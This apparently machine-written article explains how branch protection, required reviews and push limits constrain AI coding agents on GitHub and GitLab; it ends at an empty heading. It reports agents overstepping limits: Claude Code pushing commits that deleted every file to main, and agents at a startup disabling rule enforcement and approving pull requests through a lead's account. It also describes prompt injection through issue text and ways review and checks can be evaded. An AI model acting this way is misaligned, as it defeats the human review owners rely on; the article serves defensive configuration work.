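# Branch protection, required review and push limits for AI coding agents

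## Branches, pull requests and the accounts that coding agents use

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it edit files, run commands and use a code-hosting platform such as GitHub. These agents now carry out most of the steps that a human programmer would. They write a change, record it, send it to the shared copy of the code and ask for it to go live. Branch protection, required review and push limits are settings that let a code repository's owners decide who may change which version of the code, and after what checks. Programmers first devised these settings to guard against each other's mistakes, and many teams now rely on them to contain agents' mistakes.

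They are all built on git, the program most software projects use to keep the history of their files. A repository is a project's files together with that history. Each person works in a local copy, called a clone. The team also keeps a copy on a server, called the remote, which everyone treats as the shared one.

### From a commit to a live website

Suppose a developer tells an agent to correct a misspelt word on an online shop's payment page. The agent edits one file in a local copy of the repository and then makes a commit. Git's *Branches in a Nutshell* defines a commit as a snapshot of the project's files, together with the author's name and email address, a message, and a pointer to the previous commit. Git can follow these pointers back to any earlier state of the project.

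A branch is a movable pointer to one of these commits. It is stored as a small file containing the commit's 40-character identifier, so a new branch takes up almost no space. The pointer moves forward each time someone commits to the branch. By convention one branch, usually called main, holds the version that the team regards as current. Git treats main like any other branch, so any protection it has comes from rules that somebody has added. In the example, the agent creates a second branch, say "fix-spelling", and commits the correction there, which leaves main unchanged.

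So far nothing has left the machine. A push sends the new commits to the remote and moves the remote's branch to match the local one. If the agent pushes "fix-spelling", the server gains a branch and the shop's code stays the same. If the agent commits on main and pushes that, the shared version of the code changes at once, before anyone has reviewed the change.

A pull request lets colleagues review changes before they are merged. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines it as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Each pull request has a head branch, which contains the changes, and a base branch, which should receive them (here main). On its page, colleagues can read the differences line by line, comment on them and approve them. GitHub also prepares a simulated merge, which shows how the repository would look if the merge happened at that moment, and updates it whenever either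 branch moves. An author can mark a pull request as a draft, which prevents GitHub from merging it.

A reviewer then usually reads the change and approves it or asks for more work, while the platform runs automated checks, which are tests and trial builds that start when someone pushes commits. Review and checks are compulsory only if a rule on the server requires them. Both apply to the code at a particular commit, and an agent may push more commits after the approval. Merging the pull request would merge the head commit, which is the latest one on its branch, and the branch rules determine whether an earlier approval still counts for that commit.

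A merge then brings the change into main. Git can record the merge as a commit with two parents, one from each branch. GitHub's *About pull request merges* describes another option, in which the team has GitHub squash the work into a single new commit on the base branch. Either way, main now points to a version with the correct spelling.

Customers see the correction only after deployment, which puts the code on the computers that serve the website. Many teams automate this step. A git server can run a script after each push, and Git's documentation lists notifying the server that builds and tests the software as one use for such a script. Hosting companies such as Vercel can similarly start a new build of the site when main changes. These systems run after any change to main, whether it comes from a careful merge or an accidental push. The website then changes once the build finishes, often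 within a few minutes for a small site.

A developer writing for Karakun described how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pushed invalid configuration to main in two repositories. The agent had written a script to tidy up a configuration file, and it tested the script by running all of it for real instead of testing the logic in isolation. Claude then tried to undo the change from a copy that lacked the earlier history, and pushed commits that deleted every file, 151 in one repository and 723 in the other. It later restored both, but one of the deletion commits had already started a production deployment at Vercel. The live site stayed up only because the build failed and Vercel kept serving the previous version, which the developer called pure luck.

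Some teams add a final check before deployment. GitHub environments can hold a deployment until a person approves it, and Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* recommends them for code that agents produce. The check works even if every earlier safeguard has failed, provided that the deployment runs through such an environment.

### What a force push does

Every push in the Karakun incident was an ordinary push that added a commit to the branch. Even a commit that deleted everything left the older versions in the history, where Claude could restore them. A force push can do a different kind of damage because it replaces the remote branch's history instead of adding to it.

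The manual for Git's push command gives an example in which two people start from the same commit, X. The first adds commit A and pushes it, so the shared branch points to A. The second, who does not yet have A, adds commit B on top of X and tries to push. Git rejects the push because B does not descend from A, and moving the branch to B would drop A from its history. The usual remedy is to fetch A, combine the two lines of work and push the result. A force push instead overrides the rejection and moves the shared branch to B, and everyone who fetches it afterwards builds on a history without A. Commit A may remain on the server, with no branch leading to it, until Git's routine clean-up removes it, and it may survive in the first person's clone, but someone has to notice that it is missing before it can be recovered from either place.

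The same thing can go wrong inside a pull request. GitHub warns in an older edition of *About pull requests* that a force push there may overwrite commits that collaborators have based their work on.

Developers have legitimate uses for force pushes, mostly to tidy their own unfinished branches, and git has a more careful form for them. It replaces the remote branch only if that branch still points to the commit that the local copy last recorded for it. But any program that fetches updates in the background refreshes that record without merging anything, so the check passes even if the developer has never looked at the new commits. The Karakun developer tested this, and the push went through and discarded two commits. An agent that fetches while it investigates a problem can create the same situation.

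A force push overrides a check that git runs on the pusher's own machine. A server can also be configured to reject certain pushes, and forcing does not override that. This difference between local and server checks comes up in almost every case where an agent did damage.

### Whose account the server sees

When a push arrives, the server uses the credential sent with it to identify the account, then applies that account's rules. It does not use the author's name in the commit, which is text that git normally takes from the settings on the machine where the commit was made. An agent's permissions on a server therefore depend on whose credential it uses.

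Copilot cloud agent, which GitHub runs on its own infrastructure, has its own identity. (GitHub still called it Copilot coding agent in March 2026.) When someone gives it a task, it works on a branch in a temporary environment. GitHub lists Copilot as the author of each commit and the person who gave the task as co-author. It also signs the commits so that readers can verify that they came from the agent and haven't been altered since. Each commit message links to the log of the agent session, the continuous run in which the agent did the work. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced this feature. A separate identity lets the platform write rules for the agent alone. GitHub, for instance, confines Copilot's pushes to a single branch.

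An agent on a developer's own machine usually has no account of its own. It runs in the developer's terminal and uses the logins stored there. "The agent pushes with my credentials, so the server sees me," the Karakun developer wrote. A rule that protects main against the agent therefore also blocks the developer's own direct pushes. If the developer's account has a bypass permission, which is a right to push or merge without meeting the branch rules, the agent has it as well. For serious projects, the Karakun developer recommends giving the agent a separate machine account, or an app installation, whose credentials carry no bypass permission. This also keeps the agent's mistakes from appearing under a person's name.

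Whether an agent is hosted or local does not determine whether it has its own identity. Mistral AI's hosted agent, Vibe Code Web, works in a cloud sandbox but pushes with the user's access token. As a result, GitHub shows the user as the author of the pull request, according to Mistral AI's *GitHub repositories and permissions*. Mistral AI adds that the agent cannot bypass branch protections or required reviews and follows the same rules as any other contributor. Since the agent acts as the user, that assurance is probably only as strong as the rules that apply to the user's account.

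Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Code also uses the user's account, but through a proxy. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that all the agent's GitHub traffic passes through this proxy. The agent holds only a limited credential, which the proxy exchanges for the user's real GitHub token. The proxy allows pushes only to the session's current working branch. GitHub still treats the agent as the user, so the agent's replies to reviewers appear under the user's name, with a label that they came from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* warns that in repositories where comments trigger automation, such a reply could deploy infrastructure without a push.

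The account an agent uses also affects who can approve its work. A required approval prevents a pull request from merging until an account other than its author approves it. If the agent uses the developer's account, the developer is recorded as the author, so a second person has to approve. If the agent has its own account, the developer who requested the work is not the recorded author and could approve it without anyone else having read it. A platform needs an extra rule to prevent this, and GitHub has one for Copilot.

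### Four places to put a limit on an agent

A team that wants no agent to push to main can write that rule in the model's instructions, build it into the agent's program, install it in the local copy of git or set it on the server. The wording could be much the same in all four places, but the choice affects what enforces the rule and how much information is available to the enforcer.

A written instruction goes into a file that the agent reads as it works, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It can express purposes and exceptions ("ask before you merge", "stop if a push fails"), which the other three handle badly or not at all, and it can cover any action the model is aware of taking. But nothing enforces it except the model it is supposed to limit. Anthropic states in its documentation that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but do not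 change what Claude Code allows.

Claude Code's permission rules can block a command that the model tries to run. The software around the model compares each proposed command with lists of what to deny, what to ask the user about and what to allow, in that order. This filter checks the text of the command, so it can catch an explicit push but not a push made by a script that a test starts. Anthropic says that a rule of this type is not a security boundary around the program it names. Guidance from the University of Vermont adds that the agent's built-in file tools and the processes started by its commands are controlled at different layers. In the Karakun incident, the filter was a more elaborate one, a classifier that judged whether each command was safe enough to run. It allowed all the commands, which were ordinary when taken one at a time.

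A vendor that hosts its agent can filter pushes outside the environment where the agent runs. Anthropic's proxy for cloud sessions checks the push on its way to GitHub, regardless of how the command was worded or which script issued it. A developer running an agent on a laptop has no such proxy unless someone builds one.

The nearest equivalent on a laptop is a hook, a script that git runs at a set moment. A pre-push hook runs during a push, before any content is sent, and receives the name of the remote and the list of branches that the push would update. If the script reports failure, git abandons the push. Because git runs the hook on the developer's machine, the check applies to pushes from nested scripts as well as those the agent typed directly. The hook can also check for a marker that agent programs leave in the environment of every command they start, which the server cannot detect.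 The Karakun developer wrote a hook that uses this marker to block the agent's pushes to main while allowing the developer's own.

A caller can tell git to skip local hooks, and software that pushes through a programming library instead of the git command never triggers them. Git also doesn't copy hooks when somebody clones a repository, so they have to be installed on each machine. Git's documentation advises enforcing policies on the server. In its example, the local scripts only warn developers that a push will fail, while the server scripts "actually enforce the policies".

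The server's rules apply to every push, whatever machine or program it comes from. One kind of server script runs once per push and can reject all of it. Another runs once per branch and can reject one branch while accepting the rest. Platforms such as GitHub offer ready-made rules that do the same, and a branch covered by them is called a protected branch. The server can identify the account, the branch and the commits being pushed, but it can't distinguish an agent from a person unless the agent has its own identity. It also has no information about what the agent did before the push or does elsewhere, so branch rules can't stop an agent from deleting files on the laptop or changing a live database with credentials it found there.

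The hook can distinguish the agent from its owner, but it is easy to bypass. The server's limits are hard to bypass, but they can apply to the agent alone only if it has its own identity instead of a borrowed account. When the two branches in the Karakun case were emptied, the agent was using the developer's login and no hook was in place. The developer had deliberately left both main branches unprotected because they belonged to personal projects on which nobody else was pushing. The only enforced limit on those pushes was the classifier, which did not detect the danger.

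Any other case in which an agent broke something or nearly did raises the same question of which of these limits was present and whether it held. Saying that there was a rule is too vague, because the rule may have been a written instruction that the model didn't follow or a server setting that exempted the agent's borrowed account.

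## What a protected branch checks before it accepts a push or a merge

A GitHub branch has no protection until an administrator writes a rule for it and chooses what the rule checks. A branch protection rule, the older method, covers one branch or every branch whose name matches a pattern. GitHub's *About rulesets* defines the newer method, a ruleset, as a named list of rules for one repository or several in an organisation. Both are free for public repositories, but private repositories need a paid plan. A team with a private project on the free plan therefore can't protect main on the server and has to rely on limits on the agent's side.

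Only one branch protection rule can apply to a branch, but several rulesets can apply together. Where two rulesets set the same rule differently, GitHub applies the stricter version. In GitHub's own example, a ruleset requires signed commits and three reviews, while a branch protection rule on the same branch requires two reviews and a linear history. A pull request into that branch then needs signed commits, a linear history and three reviews. Anyone who can read a repository can see its active rulesets, so an auditor can check them without administrator access.

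### What the default settings refuse

Both systems block force pushes and deletion of the protected branch by default. A force push could drop colleagues' commits and also point the branch at commits that nobody approved, as GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains.

The default settings don't affect ordinary pushes, and deleting every file on a branch doesn't count as deleting the branch. So the defaults alone would not have stopped the pushes that emptied the Karakun developer's two repositories.

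An administrator has to require a pull request for every change to the branch in order to block direct pushes. This rule alone doesn't require anyone's approval, so an agent with write access could open a pull request and merge it immediately. An administrator can also restrict pushes to a list of people, teams and apps. Under a classic branch protection rule, accounts on that list must still open a pull request if another setting requires one, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, and they can't merge while a required check is failing.

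### An approval at commit 1 and a push at commit 2

Required approvals must come from accounts with write permission, and GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* states that authors cannot approve their own pull requests. A reviewer can also request changes, which blocks the merge until that reviewer approves. If the reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the review. Agents often have write permission because they need it to push their branches, so a team may want to use the setting that restricts who can dismiss reviews.

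When someone approves a diff (the set of changed lines), GitHub records its state. Several settings determine whether the approval still counts after a later push.

Suppose an agent with its own account opens a pull request with commit 1, which fixes a rounding error on invoices. The repository requires one approval and a passing check named "test". The check passes on commit 1, and a developer reads the change and approves it. The agent then pushes commit 2, which also rewrites the tax calculation.

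If dismissal of stale approvals is off, the developer's approval still counts. Once the check passes on commit 2, the pull request can merge, and the new tax calculation reaches main without anyone having read it. The Open Source Security Foundation warns about this in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, adding that an attacker could slip in dangerous code just before the merge. An agent could produce the same result by pushing one more improvement.

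If dismissal is on, GitHub dismisses the approval because the diff has changed since it was given. The pull request can't merge until someone approves it again. That can be the same developer, who would now see commit 2 in the diff.

The check must pass on commit 2 whether dismissal is on or off. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* says that results from earlier commits don't satisfy the requirement, so the pass on commit 1 no longer counts. If the checks report on GitHub's simulated merge of the pull request with main instead of on the head commit, the simulated merge must pass.

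Another rule requires that the latest push be approved by someone other than the person who pushed it. It leaves old approvals in place but requires at least one approval of commit 2 from an account other than the agent's. If the team required two approvals, dismissing old approvals would send both reviewers back to the pull request, whereas this rule would need only one of them. GitHub describes this rule as a compromise for complex pull requests and recommends dismissal to teams that worry about unapproved content being added after approval.

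The latest-push rule also covers a case that required approval alone doesn't. Suppose the developer, not the agent, pushes commit 2 to the agent's pull request and then approves it. This satisfies required approval, because the agent is still the author and the approval comes from a different account. But no other person has looked at the developer's code, so the latest-push rule blocks the merge until somebody else approves.

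Dismissing approvals takes up reviewers' time, because a diff can change even when nobody has written anything new. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied a London startup where coding agents were involved in most pull requests. GitHub dismissed 106 approvals there in under three weeks, on 84 of 332 pull requests. In 29 of those cases, the commit that triggered the dismissal only brought the branch up to date with main.

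An approval can also lapse when the merge base (the last commit the two branches share) changes. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) introduced this behaviour. The same update stopped GitHub from combining approvals given on different pull requests, which had allowed merges into a protected branch even when no single pull request had been approved.

### Required checks and the merge queue

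A required check is a named automated test run that must succeed before a merge. GitHub matches the check's name and result, and it counts "skipped" and "neutral" as success. If a filter skips a whole workflow, its checks stay pending and block the merge, but if a condition skips a single job, that job reports success. GitHub warns that a job that depends on a failed job is also skipped and may not block the merge. A pull request with a failed test could still meet the rule if the team required only the later job. GitHub recommends making such jobs run even when an earlier job fails or is skipped.

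By default, the rule also accepts a result from any source. Any person or program with write permission can set the state of a check, so an agent's account could in principle report a pass for a test that never ran. The administrator can prevent this by naming the one app that must supply the result.

Neither setting examines what the check contains, so if a pull request deletes the failing test, a check called "test" may pass on the remaining tests. Microsoft's *Enforce governance with GitHub controls* advises teams to treat renaming or removing a required check as high risk, and its example gives a platform team ownership of the workflow files where these checks are usually defined.

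Two pull requests can each pass their checks and still break main together. One might rename a function while the other adds a call to the old name. The strict form of the rule, which is GitHub's default, requires a branch to include the latest version of main before it merges. If the rename merged first, the other branch would have to be updated with it and its tests rerun. The loose form would allow the other branch to merge without the update, and the failure would show up on main.

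On a busy branch, the strict form makes authors repeatedly update their pull requests and wait for checks. A merge queue automates this. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes the steps. When someone adds pull request 1 to the queue, GitHub creates a temporary branch with the latest main plus that change, and runs the required checks there. If pull request 2 joins behind it, GitHub creates a second temporary branch with main and both changes, and tests that. If the checks fail for pull request 1, GitHub removes it from the queue, rebuilds the second branch without it and runs the checks again.

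A team can set the merge queue to let a pull request with failed checks merge as part of a group, provided that the last pull request in the group passes, since its checks cover all the changes together. This setting is meant for tests that fail intermittently. The queue is available for public repositories that belong to an organisation, and GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue* says that private repositories need the Enterprise Cloud plan. The queue only runs tests, so it adds no human review.

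### Which rule refuses which action

The table below lists actions an agent might take and the rules that should stop them, assuming the agent's account has write access but no bypass permission.

| Agent's action | Rule that refuses it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct push to main | Require a pull request | Not a default setting; someone has to switch it on |
| Force push to main | Block force pushes | On by default |
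| Deletion of main | Restrict deletions | On by default, but does not stop a commit that deletes every file |
| Approval of its own pull request | GitHub bars authors from approving; required approval then holds the merge | An approval from any other account with write access can count, even if an agent sent it |
| Merge with a failed check | Required check | The rule must name the check, and a skipped job counts as a pass |
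| Merge into an unlisted branch | None | The branch needs a rule or a pattern that matches its name |

All of this comes from specifications, which are good evidence of what a correctly configured server should refuse, but not of how teams configure theirs. Internal policies have a similar weakness. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* requires all the agency's teams to protect the default branch of every repository, with force pushes blocked, at least one approval and dismissal of stale approvals. Only the settings of the agency's repositories would show whether its teams follow these rules.

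### Unlisted branches, bypass permission and borrowed accounts

Branch rules apply only to the branches they name, and a pattern can easily miss some. According to GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository*, the pattern `qa/*` covers `qa/foo` but not `qa/foo/bar`, because the asterisk doesn't match a slash. A team that protects its release branches with a pattern like this could leave some of them unprotected without noticing.

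A merge into an unlisted branch does not change main, and the code still has to pass main's rules to get there. The risk is greater if something else, such as a deployment, depends on the unlisted branch. The history can also become hard to interpret when agents build a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each one targets the branch of the one below. In an ordinary stack, only the bottom pull request targets main, so the others can merge into each other without any rule blocking them, as seven did at Manji's company.

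GitHub's newer stack feature, still in public preview, closes much of this gap. GitHub's *About stacked PRs* says that the rules of the branch at the bottom of the stack apply to every pull request in the stack. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests* adds that this bottom branch can be any branch, so a stack built on an unprotected one presumably gains no protection.

Push rulesets block any push, to any branch, that changes listed file paths or contains files of a banned type or size. A team could use one to keep agents from pushing changes to its deployment settings. These rulesets work only in private and internal repositories on the Team plan or above, and they can't require a review.

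Administrators can bypass a classic branch protection rule unless someone selects "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". Developers are usually administrators of their own repositories, so an agent using a developer's account can often push straight to main even if the rule requires a pull request.

In a ruleset, administrators choose which roles, teams and apps go on the bypass list. They can limit a bypass to pull requests, so the holder must open one before merging past the other rules. This leaves a clearer record but doesn't require anyone to read the change. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced an exemption that skips the rules silently, whereas an ordinary bypass takes an explicit step and leaves prominent signals in the audit record. The exemption is intended for trusted automation that makes many changes, such as a migration tool. It seems a poor choice for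 a coding agent, which makes unpredictable changes and could break a rule without the agent or its owner finding out that the rule existed.

Even when the bypass list is empty, an administrator can edit or disable the rules. At Manji's company, agents working through the technical lead's account turned enforcement off for individual merges and then turned it back on. So removing administrator rights from an agent's account probably matters more than any single rule.

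The server checks which account submitted an approval, not who was using it, so an approval sent through someone else's account counts like any other. Manji found that agents had submitted approvals through the technical lead's account, and GitHub recorded them as ordinary approvals by the lead. This broke no branch rule, because the author and the approver were different accounts.

Automation with its own identity can sometimes approve changes too. GitHub (2022) added a setting for whether approvals from GitHub Actions, its system for automated workflows, count towards the required number. At the time, GitHub counted them by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. Administrators can now also choose to count approvals from the company's AI reviewer, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), but this option is off by default.

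### A code-owners file that lists only people

In a course on working with Claude, Anthropic recommends that teams wanting a person's approval require it from code owners who are people. Anthropic points out that raising the number of required approvals isn't enough, because two agents with separate accounts could supply two.

Code owners are the people or teams responsible for particular files. A text file named CODEOWNERS lists them, with each line giving a file pattern followed by its owners. In an example repository, the file's only line is `* @maria @tom`, which makes Maria and Tom owners of every file. The branch rule requires one approval and a code owner's review. One agent opens a pull request, and another agent with its own account and write permission approves it. That approval can meet the first requirement, but GitHub still refuses the merge because the second agent isn't a code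 owner. When Maria approves, both requirements are met. The agents can still open and comment on pull requests.

How well this works depends on how the file is written. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that one owner's approval is enough, even if a line names several. Naming two is still useful because an owner can't approve a pull request from their own account. If an agent uses Maria's login to open one, Tom has to approve it. Both names must be on the same line because GitHub uses only the last line that matches a file. If a later line lists a folder with no owner, any account with write access, including an agent's, can approve changes to that folder. GitHub also skips lines with invalid syntax and doesn't assign owners who lack write permission, so a spelling mistake could remove the protection from some files without stopping any merge.

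GitHub reads the CODEOWNERS file from the base branch, so an agent can't add itself as an owner in the same pull request that needs approval. It could still propose that change in an earlier pull request, so GitHub advises giving the file an owner too. The branch rule must also require the owners' review. Microsoft points out that the file is only advisory without that setting.

Manji proposes a people-only file for the startup in the study but had not yet tested it there. The documented logic supports the proposal, provided that no agent can use an owner's login. An agent with Maria's login can approve as Maria, and GitHub will accept the approval as hers. Anthropic therefore recommends in its course that code owners' credentials be kept away from agents. It also recommends turning off bypass and dismissing approvals when new commits arrive.

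Two other methods have a similar effect. A ruleset can require up to ten approvals from a named team when a pull request changes certain files, so a team with only human members would exclude agents that have their own accounts. This works only in repositories that belong to an organisation. Microsoft's example instead adds an automated check that looks for an approval from a "User" account and ignores approvals from "Bot" accounts. An agent that borrows a person's account would pass that check.

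### The same controls on GitLab

GitLab also has protected branches, and it calls a pull request a merge request. It uses code owners in its approval rules, according to tenthirtyam's *CODEOWNERS automating code review ownership* (2026), so a team there may be able to reserve approval for people in much the same way. A report in GitLab's issue tracker, *Advise that Approvers cannot approve their own Merge Requests*, describes a project with one member and one required approval. The merge request stayed blocked because its author couldn't approve it and the project had nobody else who could. The report includes a screenshot from 2017, so GitLab may have changed the behaviour since. A developer who works alone with an agent on a borrowed account has the same problem on GitHub.

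## How GitHub restricts its own coding agent

Branch rules apply to any account with write access. GitHub can restrict its own agent more tightly because GitHub runs the machine the agent works on, issues the agent's credential and operates the server that receives the pushes. Copilot cloud agent therefore has limits even in repositories with no branch rules.

In June 2025 the agent was still in public preview and was called Copilot coding agent. GitHub opened it to all paid subscribers that September (*Copilot coding agent is now generally available*, 2025), and by early April 2026 was calling it cloud agent. GitHub has loosened several of the original limits over that time, so older descriptions of the agent are no longer reliable.

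Suppose Maria and Tom, the code owners from the earlier example, maintain an online shop. Their main branch requires one approval and a passing check named "test". A customer reports that the shop can't export an invoice if the address has no postcode. The report becomes an issue (an entry in the repository's list of bugs and requests), and Maria assigns it to Copilot.

### Who can give the agent work

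Maria can do this only if she has access to the agent. Individual subscribers have it by default. On the Copilot Business and Enterprise plans, it is off until an administrator enables it. Once enabled, the agent is available in all repositories except those that someone has opted out.

She also needs write access to the repository. Anyone can comment on an issue in a public project, so a stranger could write "also remove the login check" under the bug report and hope the agent treats it as part of the task. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions from someone with no right to give them. GitHub states that the agent never receives comments from people without write access. GitHub also filters out hidden text, such as HTML comments, which a person viewing the page wouldn't see but a language model would read.

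Neither measure covers visible text in the issue. If a stranger wrote the bug report and Maria assigned it without reading to the end, any instruction in it would presumably reach the model.

Copilot used to respond to comments on its pull requests even when they didn't mention it. After users complained, GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent* that the agent would respond only to comments that mention @copilot and come from someone with write access. Reviewers can now discuss a change among themselves without the agent treating their remarks as instructions.

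### One branch, which may be somebody else's

The Copilot agent works in a temporary environment on GitHub Actions, where it can edit files and run tests. It can't access other repositories, and a firewall limits its internet connections so that it can't easily leak code.

For Maria's task, GitHub creates a new agent-only branch with a name such as `copilot/fix-invoice-export`, and Copilot can push only to that branch. If Copilot misunderstands the bug and deletes half the shop's code, main is unaffected.

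The agent also can't run `git push` or any other git command directly. GitHub allows it only "simple push operations". Because it can't write the push command itself, it can't add the force option, so it should be unable to overwrite commits that a colleague has added to the branch. This restriction also avoids much of the difficulty that permission filters have with pushes hidden in scripts.

However, Copilot sometimes pushes to branches without the copilot/ prefix. In June 2025, it could create and push to only branches with that prefix, according to GitHub's *Using Copilot coding agent effectively in your organization*. That October, GitHub (2025) let developers mention @copilot on any pull request, including one written by a person. Copilot then opened a second pull request on top of the original, which didn't change until somebody merged the second one into it.

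GitHub dropped that step in March 2026. According to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026), the agent pushes its commits straight to the existing pull request's branch and opens a separate pull request only if the developer asks for one.

Suppose Tom has opened a pull request from his own branch, `new-checkout`, and Maria comments "@copilot add a test for empty baskets". For this task the agent may still push to only one branch, but that branch is now `new-checkout`, where Tom is also working, so he may find commits he didn't expect. A rule or search that covers only branch names beginning with `copilot/` would miss these commits. The signature on each of the agent's commits identifies its work more reliably than the branch name does.

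GitHub says the agent can't push directly to the default branch, usually main, because it can push to only one branch. This may not hold for teams that use pull requests to merge main into a release branch, because main is then the pull request's own branch. A rule requiring a pull request for every change to main would protect these teams, since the agent must follow the repository's branch rules as well as its own limits.

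In at least one documented case, a branch rule stopped the agent. Copilot originally didn't sign its commits, so it couldn't work in repositories that required signatures. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) describes the fix made in April, when the agent began signing its commits. GitHub could have exempted the agent from the rule instead, but that would have set a worse precedent.

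Microsoft's training unit *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* is out of date. It still says that the agent is limited to copilot/ branches, that its commits are unsigned, and that it can't modify a pull request it didn't create. An administrator who relied on the unit wouldn't know to look for the agent's commits on other branches.

### The draft pull request and the second person

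Once Copilot has fixed the invoice export, its changes need a pull request. On GitHub's website, Maria can read the changes and ask for corrections before creating the pull request. If she assigns the task through Slack, Teams or Jira, GitHub supports only creating a pull request directly. Only the website therefore gives her the control Microsoft describes, in which a person decides whether to create the pull request.

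Copilot opens pull requests as drafts, which GitHub won't merge. Copilot can't mark a draft as ready for review, and it can't approve or merge a pull request. A person therefore has to mark the draft as ready and merge it before Copilot's changes can reach the main branch.

GitHub describes this as a requirement for human review, but the server can only verify that a person clicked, not that they read anything. In a repository without required approval, Maria could mark the pull request as ready and merge it within a few seconds.

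Maria and Tom's repository requires an approval. Copilot has its own account, so the usual ban on approving your own pull request wouldn't clearly apply to Maria. GitHub therefore doesn't count an approval from whoever asked Copilot to create the pull request. According to GitHub, Maria can still submit an approval, but the pull request stays blocked until somebody else, in this case Tom, approves it.

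GitHub said in its 2025 guidance that the restriction is meant to ensure that at least one independent developer reviews Copilot's work. This works only where the repository requires an approving review, so GitHub also advised organisations to require a second user's approval in their rulesets. A developer working alone can't meet that requirement and would have to drop it or use a bypass permission, either of which removes the protection.

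The March 2026 change created a case that the requester rule may not cover. When Maria asked Copilot to add a test to Tom's pull request, Tom couldn't approve the pull request because he was its author. Maria hadn't asked Copilot to create it, so the rule as GitHub words it wouldn't exclude her, and she might be able to give the only required approval for code she had requested. A team can test whether GitHub allows this by trying it with a harmless change. If the team has enough people, it can also require two approvals.

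If an administrator has let approvals from Copilot's code reviewer count toward the required total, the second reviewer may also be an AI. GitHub (2026) has extended that reviewer's automatic reviews to the cloud agent's pull requests.

### Why the agent's tests wait for a person

Tom wants to see the "test" check pass before he reads the change, but the check hasn't started. GitHub normally starts a repository's workflows as soon as a colleague pushes to a pull request, but after a push from Copilot it waits by default for workflow approval, a person's permission to run them.

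A workflow is a series of automated jobs, defined in a file in the repository's `.github/workflows` folder. GitHub Actions runs these jobs on a separate machine after an event such as a push. The shop's test workflow might install the software, connect to a test database and run several hundred tests. To do so, it may receive a token that lets it read from or write to the repository, and secrets such as the database password or a key for the payment provider.

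Testing code means running it. Suppose Copilot, while looking for the cause of the export bug, adds a line that prints all the program's settings. This would be harmless in the agent's own environment, but in the test workflow it could write the payment key to a log that many people can read. An injected instruction could lead to something worse, such as code that uses the workflow's token to change another branch. Either could happen before anyone had looked at the pull request.

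Code that the agent writes could do things in a workflow that the agent itself can't. GitHub keeps Actions secrets out of the agent's environment, passing in only the secrets that administrators have configured for agents, and the agent's credential can push to only one branch. But a workflow has its own credential and possibly the Actions secrets too. Workflow approval lets a person review the code before the workflow runs.

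GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* compares Copilot to an outside contributor in an open-source project. Such projects receive code from strangers, so a maintainer has to approve the workflows before they run on it. The comparison applies even though Maria put the agent to work, because the team's trust in her doesn't extend to code she hasn't read. The agent was also responding to a report written by a customer whom nobody on the team knows.

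To give permission, someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows" on the pull request. GitHub asks that person to inspect the changes first, especially any edits in the workflows folder. Those edits can alter what the workflow does with its token and secrets.

This click starts the workflows but doesn't approve the pull request or merge anything. It requires only write access, so Maria can apparently do it even though her review wouldn't count. As with the merge, GitHub can't check whether she has read the code.

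### What the wait costs

Suppose the test fails because Copilot's fix breaks invoices for foreign addresses. Maria asks for a correction and Copilot pushes again, but the workflows don't run until she clicks to approve them again. Until then, the required check has no result for the latest commit, so the pull request can't merge. If a test run takes ten minutes and Maria looks at the pull request once an hour, three rounds could take up to three and a half hours. If the workflows ran automatically, the three test runs would take half an hour.

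Maria can reduce the number of rounds by submitting her comments together, as GitHub recommends. Copilot can also run many tests in its own environment before it pushes, so the wait matters most for tests that need something the agent doesn't have there, such as the password for the test database.

GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* describes added checks that don't depend on the repository's workflows. The agent scans its new code for vulnerabilities, looks for passwords and keys left in it, and compares newly added software packages with a database of known security problems. Copilot's code reviewer also reviews the code. If any of these checks finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finishing the pull request. The checks should save Tom some work, but they look for general faults and can't replace the shop's own tests, which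 define how an invoice should look. Administrators can also turn off GitHub's checks, for instance to make the agent faster.

### The setting that skips workflow approval

In March 2026 GitHub added a repository setting that lets administrators skip workflow approval, so that workflows start as soon as Copilot pushes. Approval remained the default. GitHub acknowledged that waiting for a person delays feedback on whether the agent's code works, and it expected some teams to want faster iteration "despite the risks". GitHub warns beside the setting that unreviewed code written by Copilot may gain write access to the repository or reach its Actions secrets.

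Both the reason and the warning are sound, and the choice between them depends on what the workflows can access. Skipping the approval carries little risk for a documentation project whose only workflow checks spelling with a read-only token. For the shop, it would expose the database password and the payment key to code that nobody had read. Maria and Tom could first move those secrets to workflows that don't run on pull requests and restrict the remaining token's permissions. Microsoft lists those permissions among the things that repository and organisation settings can control.

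An administrator making this decision would want to know how often someone inspected Copilot's code, found a danger and declined to run it. GitHub doesn't appear to have published that number, or how many breakages the agent's other limits prevented. Its documentation is good evidence of what the limits are designed to block, but it doesn't show whether they have prevented much damage or mostly delayed harmless changes.

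GitHub has applied the same approval requirement to other automated accounts. According to Main Branch, a newsletter, pull requests from the account that GitHub's own workflows use have been able to run workflows since 11 June 2026, once someone with write access approves. The newsletter says approval is required because generated code shouldn't automatically start workflows that may access secrets.

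A related product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, runs coding agents inside Actions for chores such as sorting bug reports or analysing failed tests. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the agent has read-only permissions and that repository secrets are not available to its step of the workflow by default. Limiting the agent's access this way seems safer where it is practical, because it doesn't depend on a person reading carefully before each click.

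### Automations and the person behind them

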